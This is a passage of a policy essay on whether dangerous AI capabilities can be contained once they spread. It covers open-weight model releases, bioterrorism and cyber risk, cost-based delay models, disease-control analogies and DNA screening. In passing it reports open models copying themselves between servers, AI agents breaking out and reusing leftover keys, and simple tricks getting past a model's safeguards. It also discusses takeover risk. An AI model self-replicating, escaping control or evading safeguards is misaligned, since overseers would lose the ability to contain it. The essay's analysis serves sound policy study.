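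Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, separately estimated the risk of attacks by individuals and very small groups. Righetti assumed that AI would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help with planning. Without new precautions, the yearly chance of such an attack causing an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 8,000 expected yearly deaths with AI assistance. Righetti's own range was 1,200 to 305,000, so even Greenblatt's much larger number is not clearly inconsistent with it.

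Greenblatt still thought that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. Greenblatt's greatest fear is that much more powerful AI systems will take control from humans, which the post gives a roughly 30% chance. Open models let independent researchers study how AI systems work inside, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both effects might reduce the risk of a takeover. Because the expected number of deaths is large and the benefit is uncertain, Greenblatt would not campaign for release, but also advised people worried about an AI takeover not to campaign against it.

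One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, the world could have most of the benefit without the most dangerous releases. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. The post also lists abilities that would reverse its conclusion, including the ability to speed up AI research significantly and the ability to replicate and adapt without human help. In the Palisade tests, open-weight models copied themselves between poorly defended servers, which suggests that the second ability is getting closer.

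### Waiting for an early disaster

Scott Alexander, who is neutral about open models, argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people who fear them should make their predictions public and then wait. He thinks governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after one, so a campaign for early restrictions would use up a lot of political goodwill and fail anyway. In his view, such a campaign is worth the effort only if governments could not respond in time after the first disaster. He thinks this is true of an AI takeover, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

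Alexander argues that criminals might do billions of dollars of damage by hacking with open models, but that governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He expects bioterrorism to follow a similar course. Most past attacks by groups other than governments killed nobody, and he thinks AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An early attack that killed a few people would then be enough to bring a ban. Until that happened, people would keep the benefits of open models. Alexander values these models partly because they let users own their AI instead of depending on a company's permission.

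Alexander gives the strongest counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. If attacks happen once every four years on average, and AI takes two years to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand, the chance of no attack in those two years is e^(−2/4), or about 61%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If it doubled their frequency, the chance of no warning would fall to e^(−1), or about 37%, which is still high for a danger of this size. He also replies that damage from hacking would alarm governments first. That is plausible, but they might respond by improving computer security and do nothing about biology.

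After the warning, a government could ban new releases within weeks, but the models already published would remain on people's hard drives, and users could keep improving them with fine-tuning and better harnesses. Waiting for the warning is therefore safe only if the world can permanently tolerate the most capable open model published before the ban.

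## Is containment impossible once spread has begun?

Some people who compare AI with an escaped germ conclude that controls are pointless once a capable model is loose. Schneier did so after the Hugging Face break-in, and others had come close to the same conclusion years earlier by looking at how older technologies spread. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. Nobody can recall the copies of a model once its weights are public.
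2. The cost of reproducing a given capability keeps falling.
3. Many people, companies and governments want the capability.
4. One holder whom nobody controls is enough to defeat containment.
5. Containment therefore fails.

The first three premises are mostly right. Some developers have given up any legal means of recalling a model. The Chinese company Z.ai, maker of the GLM models, released a frontier-class model under a licence that lets anyone use, change, share or sell it forever, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*. Each year, training a model to a given level takes about a sixth of the computing it took the year before. Demand is also strong, partly because free weights save money. A firm that sells access to somebody else's open-weight model doesn't have to pay for the research and training, which can account for more than half of a major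 AI company's computing costs, according to the magazine Palladium.

Premise 4 is ambiguous about what one holder is enough to do. One holder is certainly enough to spread a model, since anyone who has the weights can publish them. But one holder may not be enough to do intolerable harm, depending on the capability. If the argument concludes that controls are useless, it needs premise 4 to mean that one holder is enough to do intolerable harm.

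### Suleyman's version

The best-known argument on this question is in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), he defines containment broadly, as the power to restrict a technology and, where necessary, shut it down, whether people are still developing it or already using it. He argues that inventors quickly lose control of their inventions because other people copy and adapt them. For example, Thomas Edison invented the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and was horrified when most people just wanted to play music.

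The book also cites 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread around the world, and failed attempts to hold them back, such as Ottoman restrictions on printing. This history is weaker evidence than it looks, since people call a technology general-purpose partly because it has spread everywhere. A list of such technologies will therefore include hardly any that somebody managed to contain.

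Suleyman titled one chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) explains that it must be possible because he thinks every discussion of a technology's benefits or ethics is inconsequential without it. This explains why he wants containment but doesn't show that anyone can achieve it. The two titles conflict less than they seem to, because by containment he mostly means guardrails that keep humans in charge, rather than sealing a technology in a box. His ten steps towards these guardrails include more safety research, audits, export controls to buy time and an international treaty.

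Reviewers were mostly unconvinced by Suleyman's steps for containment. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology), called many of them naive. Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for AI safety, but they thought getting the world to cooperate on AI was a much messier problem than landing on the Moon. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, wrote in his review of *The Coming Wave* for Strategic Studies Quarterly that the book overstates the threat and that bureaucracy and cost make most of the steps unattainable. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in their review of the book, accepted the problem but thought Suleyman relied too much on the nation-state, since no country can contain these technologies alone. This seems a little unfair, since Suleyman asks for a treaty, but their underlying point is sound because the governments that would have to sign it are competing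 with each other.

Suleyman has since turned to a different kind of containment, keeping control of a running AI that can improve itself. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* argues that every company and government would have to do this constantly and forever, and that nobody has a reassuring account of how. This worry is about an AI breaking out, and it would remain even if only one company had such an AI.

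### Kapoor's forecast

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, said in June 2026 that he expected nonproliferation to fail and to delay the spread of capable models by a few months at best.

American companies already hide their models' full reasoning to make distillation harder, and Anthropic bars Chinese customers, yet the gap between open and closed models has not grown. Kapoor thinks tighter restrictions might even push Chinese companies to innovate more. He adds that a ban on open models would not stop people from improving existing ones, for example by building better harnesses for hacking.

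Several groups have found that open models take three to seven months to catch up, which fits this forecast. But they measured this lag under the present controls, so it doesn't show how quickly open models would catch up under much stricter ones. A steady gap also doesn't prove that the present controls do nothing, since the gap might have shrunk without them.

Kapoor wants defenders to get broad access to capable models during the few months of delay, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers catch up. A few months is long enough to repair many software flaws, but very short for developing and manufacturing a vaccine.

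### What disease shows about the argument

A disease can sometimes be stopped after it has begun to spread. Health workers stopped the SARS outbreak that followed a laboratory escape in Beijing in 2004, even though laboratories still kept stocks of the virus.

The containment of SARS does not show that AI can be contained. SARS stopped spreading because isolation and quarantine reduced the average number of people each case infected to below one, but a published file of weights has no infectious period during which someone could isolate it. The case against containing AI has to rest on evidence about costs, demand and harm. Anyone making that case also has to define "containing", as they would for a disease.

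### Three goals for AI

The strictest goal is that nobody has the capability without permission, much like eliminating a disease. The argument shows this goal is unreachable for anything that published models can already do, but not for a model whose weights have never left the developer. In June 2026, two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, as Rasser (2026) describes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. That was possible because customers don't hold the weights. No government could have done the same to Kimi K3 after Moonshot published its weights in July.

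If rivals can rebuild a capability, unauthorised people will eventually have it, even if it is well guarded. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule alone would not be enough. Strict control also concentrates power. The LessWrong post *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* argues that the state would have to keep ultimate control of superintelligent AI, as it does with nuclear weapons, because it could not enforce rules on anyone else who had it.

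A weaker goal is to stop the number of holders from growing, like keeping R below 1. The argument is right that this goal will fail in the long run. If a capability gets cheaper every year and people want it, more of them will get it. Growth may stop only when everyone who wants the capability has it, much as an epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect. But a control can still prevent growth for a year or two. The argument also has little bearing on the frontier, where costs are rising.

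The third goal is to keep the harm tolerable, whoever has the capability. Suleyman's own example of success fits this goal. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he cites today's "unbelievably safe" aircraft as a technology that strict licensing has contained. Licensing has made aircraft safe even though they are used all over the world.

Premise 4 defeats this goal only if a single holder is likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that 50,000 people hold a dangerous capability, and each independently has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is:

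1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000 ≈ 39%

If controls kept the number of unauthorised holders to 500, the chance would be about 0.5%. Containment would have failed by the strictest standard, which allows none, but it would have prevented most of the danger.

Real controls would probably do worse than this, because they tend to keep out the least determined people first. As Commey argues, withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar one. The 500 who remain may include a hostile government or a well-funded terrorist group. If a capability is so destructive that even one such holder is unacceptable, premise 4 holds in the sense that matters, and a partial control can only buy time.

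### When enforcement becomes unaffordable

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a framework from the research institute RAND, explains how a control can fail even if nobody relaxes it. In the framework, each actor, such as a company, gang or government, compares what a capability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire. When the cost falls below that value, the actor has a reason to acquire the capability.

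As the cost of a capability falls, more actors seek it. The authorities allow some of them to have it and have to stop the rest. The number they have to stop grows every year, which makes enforcement more burdensome. The controls fail if the authorities can no longer sustain that burden.

An example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. A capability costs $100 million at first, and ten trusted companies find it worth the price. Each year the cost falls sixfold, which multiplies the number of interested actors by six. The authorities trust only the original ten. Stopping each of the others costs $1 million a year, and the authorities can spend up to $500 million.

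| Years | Cost of the capability | Actors who want it | Actors to stop | Enforcement cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $17 million | 60 | 50 | $50 million |
| 2 | $2.8 million | 360 | 350 | $350 million |
| 3 | $460,000 | 2,160 | 2,150 | $2.15 billion |

The money runs out after about 2.2 years, although the rules and the budget have stayed the same.

Sytsma suggests two ways to postpone this. One is to make the capability more expensive to acquire, through export controls and rules for cloud companies. If it became ten times as expensive for everyone outside the trusted ten, the controls in this example would last about 3.5 years. The other is to find enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises, perhaps by checking a few cloud companies instead of each of their customers. If quadrupling the number of actors only doubled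 the cost of enforcement, starting from $50 million for the first 50, the controls would also last about 3.5 years. Using both methods would extend that to about 4.8 years.

According to Sytsma, the controls fail only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Going by the steps of the framework, the three are presumably that:

- the cost of reproducing the capability keeps falling;
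- the number of actors who find it worth that cost grows well beyond the number the authorities will tolerate;
- the cost of stopping the others outgrows what the authorities can sustain.

On this reading, governments have little influence over technical progress, but they can make enforcement cheaper, and they can reduce the number of actors who find acquisition worthwhile by making it more expensive. The example also shows why falling costs alone do not make containment impossible. If only 400 actors in the world wanted the capability at any price, enforcement would never cost more than $390 million a year, and the controls could last indefinitely. Premises 2 and 3 of the impossibility argument cover falling costs and strong demand, but not the cost of enforcement.

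### How much time a control buys

The value of making a capability more expensive is easy to calculate. Suppose it costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of f each year. Someone who can spend B will be able to afford it after:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

A control that multiplies the cost by k replaces C with k × C. The difference between the two times is the delay:

delay in years = ln(k) / ln(f)

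With f = 6, someone with $1 million has to wait about 2.6 years for a capability that costs $100 million today. A control that doubles the cost to $200 million makes the wait about five months longer. A buyer with $10 million would get the capability sooner, but the control would delay that buyer by the same amount.

| The control multiplies the cost by | Delay if costs fall threefold a year | Sixfold | Thirteenfold |
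|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 31 months | 22 months |

(Thirteenfold is Epoch AI's estimate for the cost of using a model, so the last column fits a control on renting computing power better than a control on training.)

Each tenfold increase in cost adds the same delay, so long delays require very large increases. If costs fall sixfold a year, a control would have to multiply the cost by 6^10, or about 60 million, to delay spread by ten years. The formula gives roughly Kapoor's "few months at best" for a control that doubles or triples the cost. A control that made a capability ten times as expensive would delay its spread for longer.

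The formula applies only to people who have to pay to train a model. Once somebody publishes the weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it, so controls on training don't stop them.

A control may also affect only part of a project's cost. If chips make up half the cost and become ten times as expensive, the whole project costs only 5.5 times as much, and the delay is about 11 months instead of 15.

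The control may change the rate f. Expensive chips encourage developers to find methods that need fewer of them, which would raise f. But a developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, which might slow progress. The formula doesn't show which effect is larger.

Most actors have several routes to a capability, and Commey's model adds the rates at which an actor might succeed by each one. In the starting example, sophisticated attackers have a total rate of 0.95 a year, so their average wait is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. If distillation contributes 0.25 to that total, blocking it completely would lower the rate to 0.70 and lengthen the average wait to 1.43 years, a delay of only about four and a half months.

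Delaying a model's spread helps only if defenders use the time. Commey considers a developer that gives selected defenders early access and publishes the model later. The head start succeeds only if the defenders put their protection in place before the model is published and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need six months on average and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year, the chance of success is about 52% with a six-month head start and 64% with a year. Even if the developer never published the model, the chance would rise only to 68%, because some attackers would still find a substitute before the defenders were ready. In this example, helping defenders work faster would do more good than a longer delay.

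### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

Five countries had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and nine have them now. Some forecasts had predicted 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026). A dangerous technology can therefore begin to spread and then spread little further for decades.

That paper credits compulsory inspections, automatic consequences for violations and clear points of control, namely uranium enrichment, plutonium reprocessing and transfers of weapons technology. It overstates how compulsory the system was. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, all have nuclear weapons.

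The points of control probably mattered more. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and enriching it takes a large, specialised plant. Much of the physics has been public for decades, but a country still can't make a bomb without this material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes the inspection system as essentially an export cartel. Members supply nuclear material for energy and deny it to countries that want weapons, which works only because outsiders can't easily get it elsewhere.

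Lack of demand also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have built them chose not to, so controls on uranium are not the only reason so few countries have them. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains the success or failure of arms control by two factors. One is whether countries want it, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its horror. The other is whether it is feasible, which depends on whether countries can agree on clear limits, obey them, check on each other and get enough others to join.

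Suleyman's examples of other technologies fit the same pattern. Fighter jets, unlike transistors, have not become cheap, so few groups can afford them. Governments were able to ban CFCs, the refrigerator gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed. Chemical weapons have limited advantages and many drawbacks.

AI has few of these features. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and finds that coordination on AI is harder in most respects. The same models and hardware serve civilian and military purposes, AI has no close substitute, and leading the field brings prestige instead of stigma. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but if it gave up advanced AI it would also lose much of the civilian benefit.

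Even the barrier to nuclear proliferation may not last. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Herzog, 2025) describes a race between technologies that help countries build nuclear weapons secretly and those that help others detect that work.

### Can chips do the job of enriched uranium?

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. AI Frontiers notes that Taiwan's TSMC dominates their production. TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. A government that can influence these three companies can influence who gets the best chips.

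The article still rejects the comparison. Smugglers have reportedly brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. The article describes export controls as a way to gain time, which is also Sytsma's conclusion. But that time is useful in itself, and the article's claim that AI has no controllable input is too strong for frontier models, since their developers need huge clusters of chips that are hard to hide.

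As software improves, training a model to a given capability takes fewer chips each year, so the scarcity of chips does less to contain older capabilities. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink much from year to year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If that amount fell sixfold a year, as the computing needed to train a model does, a bomb would need only about three grams after five years. Chips also have many legitimate uses, so a government can't treat everyone who wants eight of them as a suspect.

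AI Frontiers adds that if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, countries will have less reason to collect large numbers of controlled chips. Limiting large clusters would then have little effect on most misuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are such a chokepoint for training the next frontier model, but a much weaker one for running models that are already public.

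Even after models with those older capabilities are everywhere, the other things an attacker needs to cause harm may stay scarce. Sytsma recommends using the time gained through controls to protect those things. In biology, for example, an attacker needs synthetic DNA, which only a limited number of companies make to order. Hacking offers fewer such opportunities because most of it happens on a computer.

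## Which disease-control measures have a working counterpart for AI?

Controls on chips can delay the spread of an AI capability, but it will probably spread eventually. Health officials are in a similar position once a disease gets past its first few cases. They watch for new infections, trace contacts, quarantine people, vaccinate, and protect those most at risk. Each of these measures relies on some feature of the disease or its victims, so an AI version will work only if the AI case shares that feature.

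### Watching for misuse

Surveillance worked against SARS because infected people fell ill and went to doctors, who could report them. The nearest AI measure is for companies to monitor how customers use their models, which is how Anthropic found five cases of worrying biological research. But nobody can monitor a person who runs a downloaded model at home, much as surveillance that relies on doctors' reports misses people who spread a disease without showing symptoms.

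The formula for isolating patients therefore has a rough equivalent. If θ is the share of misuse that happens on private machines, and companies detect a share ε of the rest, then:

share of all misuse detected = ε × (1 − θ)

If companies detect 80% of the misuse on their own services, but half of all misuse happens elsewhere, they detect only 40% of the total. Unlike patients, who can't choose to have no symptoms, criminals who fear detection can switch to a downloaded model. Better monitoring may therefore raise θ, the share of misuse that happens outside these services, which would offset part of the benefit.

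Companies also miss misuse on their own services. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that no company hosting GLM-5.3 stepped in when Epoch AI had the model build attacks on Firefox. The researchers had called the task a security exercise but otherwise behaved just as attackers would.

Defenders can also watch for attacks instead of watching users. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in without knowing whose model was responsible, much as a hospital can report a cluster of unexplained pneumonia before anyone has identified the germ. Watching for attacks works against downloaded models too, but only after an attack has begun.

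### Tracing contacts

Contact tracing works when each patient has met a limited number of people and health workers can reach them in time. Health workers did this in Beijing in 2004, but nobody could trace everyone who receives a popular open-weight model, because people download it millions of times a month and can pass copies on to strangers.

AI chips are easier to track than model files. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep track of high-end AI chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location checks into the chips. This would find people who could train or run a large model, but not people who only have a copy of one.

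Chip tracking is still weak. *Five Things* cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's AI computing power. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, which shows that little is known about where the chips went.

Contact tracing has a much closer counterpart after a breakout. Investigators can follow an AI from machine to machine through system logs and the login keys it used, then cancel those keys. Hugging Face did this in July. OpenAI missed some keys that its agents had left behind, and other agents later used them to get back in.

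### Quarantine before and after release

Quarantine can be temporary because patients stop being infectious. Published weights can be copied indefinitely, so a hosting site that removed a model would have to keep it off permanently, and copies elsewhere would remain. A developer can isolate a model much more easily if it runs only on the developer's own servers.

The word "quarantine" comes from the forty days that ships once had to wait before their crews could land. Developers can similarly hold back a model before they release it. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai judged its model GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay protects people only if the developer uses it to fix something,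 or is willing to keep the model private when the tests go badly.

### Patching, and protecting the weakest targets

Patching is the nearest counterpart to vaccination, but users have to install a patch before attackers learn from it how to exploit the flaw it fixes. To measure how much time this leaves, Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each new version of Firefox. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox now releases updates every week, which may still be too slow.

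The researchers' results also give defenders some hope. The attacks on the latest versions of Firefox needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections, and Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on computing. The researchers advise software makers to keep a fix private until they are ready to release it, a precaution that vaccine makers have never needed.

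Health officials can also protect the people a disease would hurt most, for instance by vaccinating the elderly first. This requires knowing who is vulnerable, but not who is infected. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that are poorly defended now. Securing these systems helps no matter which model an attacker uses or how they got it, but many of these organisations lack the staff and money to do the work.

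| Disease measure | Nearest AI measure | What makes the original work | Is it present for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Monitoring how customers use models | Most infected people fall ill and see a doctor | Only for models on a company's servers |
| Contact tracing | Following an AI through logs; tracking chips | Patients have few contacts, and tracers reach them in time | Largely after a breakout, partly for chips, not for downloaded weights |
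| Quarantine | Taking a model offline or off hosting sites | Patients stop being infectious | No, but a developer can switch off a model it hosts |
| Vaccination | Patching software | Protection arrives before exposure | Yes, if users install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw |
| Protecting those most at risk | Securing hospitals, power grids and similar targets | Officials know who would suffer most | Yes, whichever model the attacker uses |

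### Adapting to a capability that has spread

Patching and protecting vulnerable targets carry over best because they do not depend on finding the copies. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, built a general framework around this idea. They divide the path to harm into five stages. Somebody develops a capability, other people get access to it, somebody uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI safety rules act on the first two stages. Adaptation means accepting that a capability exists and has spread to a given extent, and then reducing the damage at the last three:

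- **Avoidance** makes dangerous use harder or more costly, for example by restricting materials an attacker needs or punishing offenders.
- **Defence** makes it less likely that a dangerous use succeeds.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after it has succeeded.

Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into giving access to secret files. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, which is avoidance. It could train them to spot such emails, which is defence. It could also keep some misleading documents among its real ones, which is a remedy because it makes stolen files less useful.

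Climate policy has the same distinction, between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure the result. They define resilience as a society's capacity to do this, and admit that the process can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, but open-weight models catch up with closed ones in months.

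In later work, Toner's "adaptation buffer" sets a deadline for the cycle, and RAND's framework recommends using the time gained through controls to protect whatever else an attacker needs. It is unclear how much these writers drew on the 2024 paper, and Toner credits other work for several of her biosecurity suggestions. But the paper's distinction between limiting a capability and adapting to it recurs throughout the main policy dispute about dangerous models.

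### Nonproliferation or resilience?

Hendrycks and colleagues favour nonproliferation, meaning that governments should keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other "rogue actors". They propose tracking AI chips, which they compare with uranium and chemical weapons ingredients. They also want companies to guard model weights against theft and build safeguards that detect and block malicious requests, much as DNA suppliers turn down orders for known pathogens. They argue that all countries have an interest in nonproliferation, even those competing to build the most powerful AI.

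In reply, Toner accepts nearly all of their reasoning. She agrees that AI may make it much easier to attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, that some people will try, and that current defences can't reliably stop them. But because the cost of a given capability keeps falling, she thinks trying to restrict it permanently would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

Toner proposes instead using the buffer between when it becomes clear that a dangerous capability is coming and when that capability is widely available. Better forecasts and tests can start this period earlier, and temporary restrictions can extend it, so she supports keeping the newest models private for a while. In the meantime, governments could help the operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, build the best models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and develop antivirals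 that work against many viruses. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field and that these are only examples.

Toner acknowledges that this could fail. The buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make. Several dangers could arrive at once. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking, which might leave almost no buffer.

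Toner also excludes loss of control from her argument. People have often adapted to criminals' use of new technologies, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. So even if she is right about misuse, the world may not be able to adapt to an AI that copies itself and works around its opponents' defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan object more strongly to government restrictions. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on releasing certain models could do all three. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and wanted a way to read encrypted messages. It eventually dropped the export restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

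They also point out that defenders have adapted to powerful hacking tools before. Automated programs have been better than people at finding certain flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. This precedent supports wide access, but less strongly than it seems to, because turning a flaw into a working attack used to require considerable skill, and GLM-5.3 did much of that work by itself.

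Kapoor and Narayanan's best argument is that nonproliferation is brittle. If a country relies on keeping models scarce and someone finds a much cheaper way to train them, the country has little else to protect it. Resilience spreads the protection across many organisations, but those organisations all have to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at coordinating such work. A fair comparison has to assume both that restrictions will leak and that resilience will be underfunded.

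The two sides agree on a good deal. Toner wants temporary restrictions, while Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls as a modest step and accept that tests before release could give defenders more time. They disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about whether a restriction should be permanent or end once defenders are ready. How useful a temporary restriction is depends on what defenders do with the time, and Anthropic's Mythos model provided a real test of this.

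### What defenders did with the Mythos head start

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and at first restricted it to the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing. According to *Five Things*, when Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, the White House resisted, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Restricting a model keeps out defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic did widen the programme in early June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

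Open-weight models then caught up within months. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, under a licence that lets people use and alter them freely. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make organisations register before they can use the models best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

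Whether GLM-5.3 fully matched Mythos depends on the test. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described it as close to Mythos rather than equal. On 29 September Anthropic announced that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos had "now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

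Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a broader index and finds that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. If the lag is measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was at the level closed models had reached in January or February, somewhat below Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, may be stronger at cyber tasks, according to early results that Ament and colleagues cite.

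The head start therefore lasted about five months if GLM-5.3 was good enough, or seven if only Kimi K3.1 Pro was. That is close to the lag AISI had measured for earlier models.

Defenders found far more flaws in this time than they fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by early November. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. About 1,650 of the findings were duplicates, and the makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

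The figure of 217 fixes, which Poireault (2026) publicized widely in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, is almost certainly too low as a measure of what the programme achieved. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in a single version of Firefox. The count probably misses many fixes that Anthropic's partners made to their own code, and Anthropic's records may not include some fixes made by others. The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is still large enough to matter, especially for the volunteers who maintain open-source programs.

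Finding a flaw first does not guarantee that users will be safe from it. Paganini (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* that by October attackers were exploiting a flaw Mythos had found in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program. By November, VulnCheck had identified only two such cases among the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic. Attackers may have exploited others without anyone noticing.

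The amount of harm the delay prevented is harder to estimate. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for over a month, with little sign of the predicted disaster. A rush of serious flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to the original view, though nervously, and admitted that "fine" understated the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

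The quiet September and the busy October are both inconclusive. Defenders had been using Mythos for almost five months when GLM-5.3 came out, so their work may partly explain the quiet September. A rush of newly disclosed flaws can mean that defenders, and not only attackers, are finding more of them. The episode shows fairly clearly that a leading company can give defenders several months. It also shows that several months is too little if most flaws are still unrepaired.

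### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In biology, defenders can control access to synthetic DNA, which an attacker needs in addition to the model. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This would count as avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms. It works even if the customer got advice from a downloaded model with no safeguards, because the order still has to go through a supplier.

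Until recently, American screening relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy, 15 months after its deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, sets out the main rules:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.
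- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a genetic sequence, and must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test whether suppliers and their screening systems can catch dangerous orders.

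Violators can lose their federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is its biggest gap. Suppliers with only private customers therefore have little reason to pay for screening. The policy is also unlikely to cover terrorists, who probably would not seek federal grants. A future president could change the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding.

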